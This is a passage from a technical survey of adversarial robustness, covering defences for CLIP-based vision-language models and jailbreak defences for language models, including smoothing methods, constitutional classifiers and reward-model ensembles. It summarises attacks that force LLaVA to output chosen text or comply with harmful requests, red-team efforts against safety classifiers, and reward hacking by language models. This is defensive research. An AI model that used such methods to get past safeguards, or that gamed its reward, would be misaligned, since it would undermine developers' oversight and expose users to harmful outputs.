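Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models, for which robustness of 78% and 51% was claimed, because they were not public. These models had been trained for longer, in some cases with adversarial training. Some of their claimed robustness may be real, since adversarial training usually provides some, but the published figures came from the same AutoAttack evaluation that had overestimated the smaller models' robustness by 34 to 51 points.

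## Pre-trained vision-language models and the effect of scale, 2022 to 2026

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their defence on a network pre-trained on about a million labelled photographs. CLIP, a public model from 2021, learned from 400 million images from the web, each paired with a text. It has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every text. If s_ij is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of image i and text j, and τ is a constant, CLIP minimises

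$$L_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term rewards the encoders when an image matches its own text better than the other texts, and the second rewards them when a text matches its own image better than the other images. A user can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a text such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose text embedding makes the smallest angle with the image embedding.

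The loss is computed only on unaltered images, so an encoder can match every pair well and still move an embedding a long way when an attacker changes the pixels slightly. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the large version of the image encoder, which had been trained on 400 million images without adversarial examples. Its accuracy across 13 datasets averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, half the usual budget for ImageNet.

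### A weakness shared through the encoder

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo write captions and answer questions about pictures. Both connect CLIP's unchanged image encoder to a language model, so they share the encoder's weakness to adversarial attacks. On a set of everyday photographs, LLaVA's captions scored 115.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. A white-box attack at 4/255 reduced the score to 3.1.

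LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models, but attacks transfer between them. Images computed against LLaVA reduced OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3, and images computed against OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's from 115.5 to 25.5. The attacks transfer this well because they need to fool the image encoder, which both systems share.

An attacker can also choose what LLaVA writes. Schlarmann and colleagues picked six target texts, including a web link and a false warning about vaccines, and tried each on 25 images. With perturbations of up to 2/255, all 150 attempts made LLaVA produce the target text. The attack took 10,000 steps per image and did much worse with only 500 steps.

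*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) studies perturbations that an attacker computes using only a public encoder, without knowing which system will use it. These perturbations can mislead classifiers later built on the encoder, even if a classifier's owner has tuned the encoder on their own data.

Lei and colleagues' defence, ZePAD, is an ensemble of three encoders. Two are public encoders with different kinds of pre-training, which the defender tunes adversarially. The third learns only from the defender's own unaltered images. The ensemble's answer depends on how confident each part is, and the design assumes that the third encoder will be less confident about attacked images. Lei and colleagues report large gains in robustness with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, average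 accuracy on unaltered images of house numbers rose from 66.41% to 94.59%, probably because the third encoder had trained on such images.

The confidence rule may work against perturbations computed on a different encoder, but it is a weak defence against a white-box attacker, who can also optimise for confidence.

### Three ways to tune the image encoder

Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA, in 2022. It tunes the image encoder on ImageNet and leaves the text encoder fixed. Let t_k be the text for class k and y the correct class. PGD looks for the change δ that maximises

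$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

and training then adjusts φ to reduce this loss. Mao and colleagues reported an average gain in robustness of more than 31 points over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two drawbacks of the loss. It uses only the texts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so tuning can distort the embeddings of other subjects. It also depends only on an embedding's direction, so tuning can change the embedding's length, which LLaVA uses as well.

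Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor texts. If φ₀ is the original encoder, the loss for an image is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

Training pulls the embedding of the attacked image towards the one the original encoder gives the clean image. Moving an embedding by a distance η provably changes its cosine with any text by at most 2η/‖φ₀(x)‖. An attack that moves it no further than η therefore cannot change CLIP's answer if the best class's cosine exceeded the second-best's by more than twice that bound. A small enough loss would protect every classifier built on the encoder, whatever its classes. It would also leave the embeddings of unaltered images almost unchanged, so the new encoder could replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining.

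The table compares the two methods' results on the large encoder, in per cent. All tuning used ImageNet, and the attacks were the two Auto-PGD versions from AutoAttack.

| Encoder and tuning budget | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, unaltered | 13 other datasets, 2/255 | 13 other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
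| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it uses in training. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about seven more points of ordinary accuracy at the same tuning budget. Its advantage in robustness is much less certain, because the half-point lead at 4/255 comes from a single dataset, PCAM, which has two classes of tissue image. All the encoders score about 50% on PCAM without an attack, no better than guessing, and an encoder that gives nearly every image the same label will look robust. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

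FARE's benefit is clearer in LLaVA. Over two captioning and two question-answering tasks, LLaVA's average score on unaltered images was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA, with both robust encoders tuned at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the scores fell to 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0. With either robust encoder, none of 150 attempts to make LLaVA output the attacker's chosen text succeeded. However, forcing an exact text is harder than spoiling a caption, and the ordinary attack still reduced the FARE version's caption score from 102.4 to 40.9.

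The robust encoders also helped against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. With FARE and no attack, it complied with 13. At 64/255, it complied with 36 with the original encoder and 23 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because attacks of this kind are still improving.

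AdvFLYP, the third method, keeps CLIP's original loss and changes only the images. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, tune the image encoder on a million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\big(\{(x_i+\delta_i,\,t_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

Each image now has its own text t_i, and the attack perturbs the whole batch jointly to make images match the wrong texts. A fuller version adds two penalties. The first keeps the attacked images' embeddings close to those of the clean images and to those from the original encoder. The second does the same for the attacked images' matches with the texts.

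Xing and colleagues tuned a smaller CLIP encoder at a budget of 1/255 and tested it on 14 datasets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with attacks at the same budget. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR extend TeCoA.

| Tuning method | Unaltered images | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03 | 3.06 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.45 | 21.92 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 33.77 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 35.85 | 33.89 |
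| TGA-ZSR | 53.28 | 37.93 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.27 | 35.99 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.84 | 39.15 | 37.74 |

Basic AdvFLYP scored just under three points higher than TeCoA on both unaltered and attacked images. The web data and the loss both seem to matter. Using the contrastive loss on ImageNet with fixed class texts gave no advantage over earlier methods. Writing a separate caption for each ImageNet image helped, but less than using image-text pairs from the web. In the fuller version, the penalty on text matches provided most of the extra robustness, and the penalty on embeddings restored accuracy on unaltered images.

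FARE was far less robust than TeCoA in Xing and colleagues' tests, although the two were about equal in the earlier tests. They used a smaller encoder and two attack steps in training instead of ten, so the results don't show which method is more robust in general.

TGA-ZSR led every earlier method under PGD but had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack, so its 25.41% average over the study's three attacks is a poor measure of its security. All these methods also did badly against perturbations larger than those they were trained on. At 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.15% for AdvFLYP and 2.49% for TeCoA.

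Later in 2026, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) combined FARE's loss with a contrastive loss on captions, and reported greater robustness than earlier methods in classification, captioning and question answering. These methods leave the text encoder unchanged. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that the text encoder also needs protection, and adapts the same kind of loss to changes in the text.

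### Facing attacks from the start of pre-training

Adversarial tuning takes little computation because it starts after pre-training. Schlarmann and colleagues passed through ImageNet twice, with ten PGD steps per image, and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training, which had processed 400 million images 32 times. Running the same attack throughout the original training would take roughly 5,000 times as much computation as the tuning did. Wang and colleagues call adversarial training from scratch impractical for large vision-language models.

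The computation might be acceptable if one developer did it once and every user inherited the robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues had shown in 2019 that adversarial pre-training helps when adversarial tuning follows. For users to skip adversarial tuning, the robustness would have to survive ordinary adaptation, but in 2020 ordinary tuning of all layers had removed it completely.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that robustness can carry over if adaptation leaves the parameters alone. The proof concerns in-context learning, in which a model receives n labelled examples of a new task along with the input it must classify. The examples are clean, but an attacker may move the new input by up to ε√d in ℓ2. The model is a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, with a simplified attention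 mechanism. In each task, an input with label y = ±1 has the form

$$x = y\,U a, \qquad a\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)$$

U is a rotation or reflection that changes from task to task, while μ and Σ stay the same. A new task therefore contains the same pattern in a new orientation. Before the rotation, the best possible classifier under attack weights the features by

$$w = (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu$$

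where λ is zero without an attacker and rises with the budget.

An example with two features shows what λ does. Suppose one feature is strong but noisy, with mean 2 and variance 1, and the other is weak but consistent, with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 2 and 20, and accuracy is 99.8%. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 exploits the large weight on the weak feature and reduces accuracy to 23%. The best weights against this attacker are about 1.54 and 0.65, which give 93.8% accuracy under attack and 98.1% without an attack.

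Ordinary pre-training teaches the transformer the first kind of weights, because those minimise errors on unaltered inputs. Kumano proves that its robust error then stays above the minimum even with unlimited tasks and examples. The exception is when all the features that carry information about the label have the same variance, since both sets of weights then point in the same direction. After adversarial pre-training on T tasks, the robust error exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times

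$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{n}$$

with high probability. The theorem assumes that training finds the best parameters within a bounded range, and that the attacker's budget is smaller than the length of μ. It also needs enough layers, at least one for each distinct variance among the informative features. A separate proof covers training by gradient flow, but only for two layers and with most parameters fixed.

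Robustness lowers ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data, as it did in the two-feature case. Robust prediction can also need a number of examples proportional to √d to get as close to its minimum error as ordinary prediction gets to its own with one example. Schmidt and colleagues found the same growth for training data in 2018.

Kumano also pre-trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to tell pairs of photograph classes apart, then tested them on new classes. On Caltech-256, adversarial pre-training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes, and lowered ordinary accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

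The theorem makes one-off adversarial pre-training plausible in principle. But it applies to tasks that share a mean and covariance, which real tasks do not, and Kumano says the practical value of such pre-training at the scale of modern foundation models is unknown.

### Synthetic images and a predicted ceiling

For CIFAR-10, researchers have measured much more precisely what extra data and computation bring. A diffusion model can generate new training images in any quantity. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

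$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E stays the same. B and E depend on image quality, which the team measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. With good synthetic images, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate. Earlier leading models were too large for the amount of data they trained on.

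The next table shows how far this approach raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 model | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model of early 2023 | 267 | 70.69 |
| The same approach with a modified architecture, 2023 | – | 71.07 |
| Smaller network with more data, 2024 | 79 | 71.59 |
| Largest network, 500 million training samples, 2024 | – | 73.71 |

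The last figure was the highest on RobustBench in mid-2024, and the network that achieved it had 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The two 2024 networks were trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones. A further network, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7%. Each of these models is a single network with no adversarial pre-training on another dataset. The closest the 2024 training method comes to an ensemble is weight averaging, which averages one network's parameters over the course of training and adds no computation at prediction time. A defender could still use such a network as the robust half of a mixed classifier.

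The 73.71% is almost 19 points above the AutoAttack result for the network that Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained adversarially in 2019. Training methods, architecture and computation have all changed since then, so synthetic data cannot account for the whole difference.

Further gains seem likely to require much more computation. The best network, which classifies small images into ten classes, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, at least a fortieth of the total for the language model Llama 7B. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimate that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to reach it. That estimate extends the fitted curve to almost a billion times the computation of the largest run and assumes today's training methods,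 so it is better evidence that scaling alone is impractical than that the limit is near 90%.

The human figure comes from three members of the team, who classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, assuming people would get all the other images right. But AutoAttack generated the changes to fool the network, and people might do worse against changes designed to fool them.

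With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed an object from another class. This undermines the usual justification for the 8/255 budget, that no change within it alters the true label. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%, so most of the network's remaining errors are on pictures that people can still recognise.

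## The three methods applied to language models, 2023 to 2026

For images, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives the defender a fixed region to protect, although an attacker can sometimes change what the picture shows within it. Text has no comparable region. Characters and words are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a small fraction, and the number of edits is a poor guide to the change in meaning. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a request without changing its meaning. The attacker also usually writes the whole input, so there may be no original to measure a distance from.

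Most of this work concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer. Since the output is free text, a judge must decide whether each response is harmful. The judge is often another language model, and its mistakes affect the measured rate.

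### Voting on randomly altered prompts

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted Gaussian smoothing to prompts by using random character changes as the noise. They had noticed that jailbreaks containing a computed, meaningless string of characters usually fail if a few of those characters change. Their defence makes N copies of a prompt, randomly alters a share q of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge marks each response as harmful or harmless, and the defence returns one of the responses that match the majority verdict.

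Let α be the probability that a single altered copy gets a harmless response. With an odd number of copies, the vote stops the attack with probability

$$\sum_{t>N/2}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

For three copies and α = 0.8, this probability is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 0.90. With 11 copies it is 0.99. But if α = 0.4, three copies stop the attack 35% of the time and 11 copies only 25%. As with images, the vote helps the defender only if a single copy usually gives the right result, which here means α is above one half.

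To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attacker's string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. Altering 5% of the prompt replaces eight characters. If two changes are enough to break the string, their formula gives α ≈ 0.99. If it takes five, α is about 0.50 and an odd number of votes is no better than one. Altering 10% of the prompt in that case raises α to 0.99.

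This guarantee is much weaker than Cohen's certificate for images, which holds for every attack within its radius. Here k depends on the attacker's string, which the defender does not know in advance, and an attacker can look for a string that survives more changes. Jailbreaks in ordinary language often survive many typing errors.

The results fit this account. On Vicuna, an open model, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of a character-string attack from 98% to below 1%. It only halved the success rate of an attack written in ordinary language on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack computed on a differentiable substitute for the defence. This attack did no better than the non-adaptive one, but the substitute may have been a poor match for the defence.

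Altering characters also makes harmless prompts harder to understand. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physics fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant with no loss on an instruction-following test. It treats a prompt as an attack only if all N responses are harmful, and otherwise returns the model's response to the unaltered prompt. Taken literally, this rule would let through any attack that failed on even one copy. But they report that the variant was about as robust as the main defence, so the code probably differs from the description.

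The defence needs N model responses for each prompt. Even two copies of the prompt reduced the attack success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 13.9%. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation, because computing one string takes about 256,000 queries. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but for 20 copies it is about four. The attacker also computes a string only once and may be able to reuse it, while the defender has to generate the extra responses for every prompt, including harmless ones.

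### Rewriting the prompt

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the random typing errors with seven kinds of rewriting that should preserve meaning. The language model corrects the spelling, changes the verb tense, substitutes synonyms, translates, summarises, paraphrases or reformats the prompt. The defence then takes a vote among the responses, as before. A small network chooses the rewrites for each prompt, and is rewarded during training when the defence refuses jailbreaks and answers harmless prompts correctly.

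The table shows percentages for Vicuna. The first two attack columns use jailbreaks computed on the undefended model. Erase-and-check, an earlier defence, searches parts of the prompt for harmful content.

| Defence | Character strings | Ordinary language | Ordinary language, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 76 | 46.8 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 28 | 22.9 |
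| SmoothLLM, characters swapped | 0 | 46 | 48 | 18.7 |
| Summarising only | 4 | 28 | 38 | 29.1 |
| Random choice of rewrite | 8 | 44 | 58 | 30.7 |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2 | 20 | 34 | 44.2 |

The learned choice kept nearly all of the model's helpfulness, whereas SmoothLLM lost more than half of it on this test. The learned choice's advantage in robustness is less certain. Each success rate comes from 50 harmful requests, so the sampling error on the 34% is about 13 points either way. The network had also trained on both kinds of attack in the table. A third attack, which was not in its training, succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 28% against summarising alone.

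The network preserves helpfulness by learning to give harmless prompts light rewrites, such as spelling correction, and suspicious ones heavier rewrites, such as summaries. It therefore acts partly as a jailbreak detector. If an attacker can make a prompt look harmless to the network, the prompt will probably get only a light rewrite.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches, much as denoised smoothing does for images. The defence first alters random characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then applies one of Ji's seven rewrites to restore normal text. If most copies get an answer instead of a refusal, the defence returns the model's answer to the original prompt.

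In tests on Vicuna, an adaptive attack in ordinary language succeeded 22% of the time against the defence, compared with 28% against semantic smoothing and 60% against SmoothLLM. The defended model followed 36.7% of instructions, close to the 38.1% without a defence. Running one copy took 0.7 seconds, two took 1.6 seconds and ten took 7.7 seconds. With two copies, the defence still reduced the success rate of a character-string attack on Llama 2 from 49.4% to at most 1%.

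The guarantee in the title again depends on α, here the probability of a refusal on one copy. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, the theorem requires

$$\alpha \ge \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{2N}}$$

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires α to be at least 0.89. An exact calculation shows that 0.70 is enough, although Lin, Niu and colleagues call the bound tight. With two copies, the formula requires a probability above one, so it guarantees nothing for the faster version. The theorem also doesn't show that α will exceed one half for a new attack. To conclude that it will, Lin, Niu and colleagues assume that refusals become more likely at some minimum rate as the alterations increase.

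The defence has no usable gradient, so its adaptive test used only a black-box attack. Lacking a usable gradient had rarely protected image defences for long. In 2025, adaptive tests showed that published defences for language models were much weaker than claimed. The attack success rates reported for these smoothing methods are therefore best read as lower limits.

### Ensembles of safeguard classifiers

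Developers can also leave the prompt unchanged and use separate classifiers to block harmful exchanges. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains such classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines one classifier for the user's input with another for the model's output. The output classifier updates its score as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. Either classifier can block an exchange, which makes it harder for an attack to succeed but also means that an error by either one can block a harmless exchange.

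People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that extracted detailed answers to most of the test questions, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version, which was not part of this human testing, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of jailbreaks in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone.

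Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found gaps in this design, partly because the output classifier saw an answer without the question. They replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the whole exchange, and then reduced its cost with an ensemble of two very different members. The first is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe costs almost nothing. The second is a separate language model, fine-tuned as a classifier. It runs only if the probe's score passes a threshold, and the system then combines their raw scores:

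$$z = 0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$$

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Adding the probe to an external classifier also reduced missed attacks more than adding a second external classifier did. This matches the results for smoothed ensembles of image classifiers.

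The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so fewer than 1% of escalated exchanges ended in refusal. The probe can flag this much traffic because a false alarm only adds computation. But an attack that keeps the probe's score below the threshold never reaches the second classifier, so the ensemble provides no extra protection against it.

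In the next table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Computation is shown relative to the 2025 design.

| System | Computation (%) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
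| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage external classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The evidence that the probe system saves computation is strong. It used about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, although newer models and other engineering changes account for part of the difference. The evidence that the probe system is more robust is weaker. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Across the three newer systems, testers found eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate.

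Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the ensemble explains little of the fall. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage external classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Ensembles of reward models

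Developers also score a language model's answers during training with a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Much like an attacker, it can exploit the reward model's mistakes to raise its score, which is known as reward hacking.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. At each of three sizes, they pre-trained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

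All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed more on language model answers that had been optimised to score highly on one of them, especially when the reward models came from different pre-training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models from different pre-training runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

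The training loss for a reward model depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. Taking the median or minimum score across models would then be meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of several summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single model had picked it, 87.3% when the ensemble's members shared a pre-training run, and 90.0% when they did not. The larger model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and might share their errors, but the ensembles also did better when a separate language model was the judge.

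Pre-training the ensemble's members differently did not remove the errors they all shared. After training for helpfulness with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. In another task, summaries roughly doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, every member gave high scores to the same habit, so averaging could not correct it. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same way on answers far from their training data.

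Pre-training five models takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less because they add several small output layers or sets of adjustments to one shared model. It also describes a method that averages the parameters of several reward models into one. Sharing a pre-trained model removes the variety that comes from separate pre-training, which was the kind that helped most in Eisenstein's tests.

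### Whether larger models are more robust

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of pre-trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for six classification tasks without adversarial training. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to attack. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

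Larger models were consistently more robust in a test of refusals, but they had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues think the safety training explains the difference, because larger models needed fewer examples to become robust in adversarial training. However, larger models needed more computation to reach the same robustness. At every size tested, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but only if the trend continues well beyond 14 billion parameters.

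Later results are also mixed. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones resisted one type of attack better but showed no equivalent gain against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had apparently had no adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as size increased.
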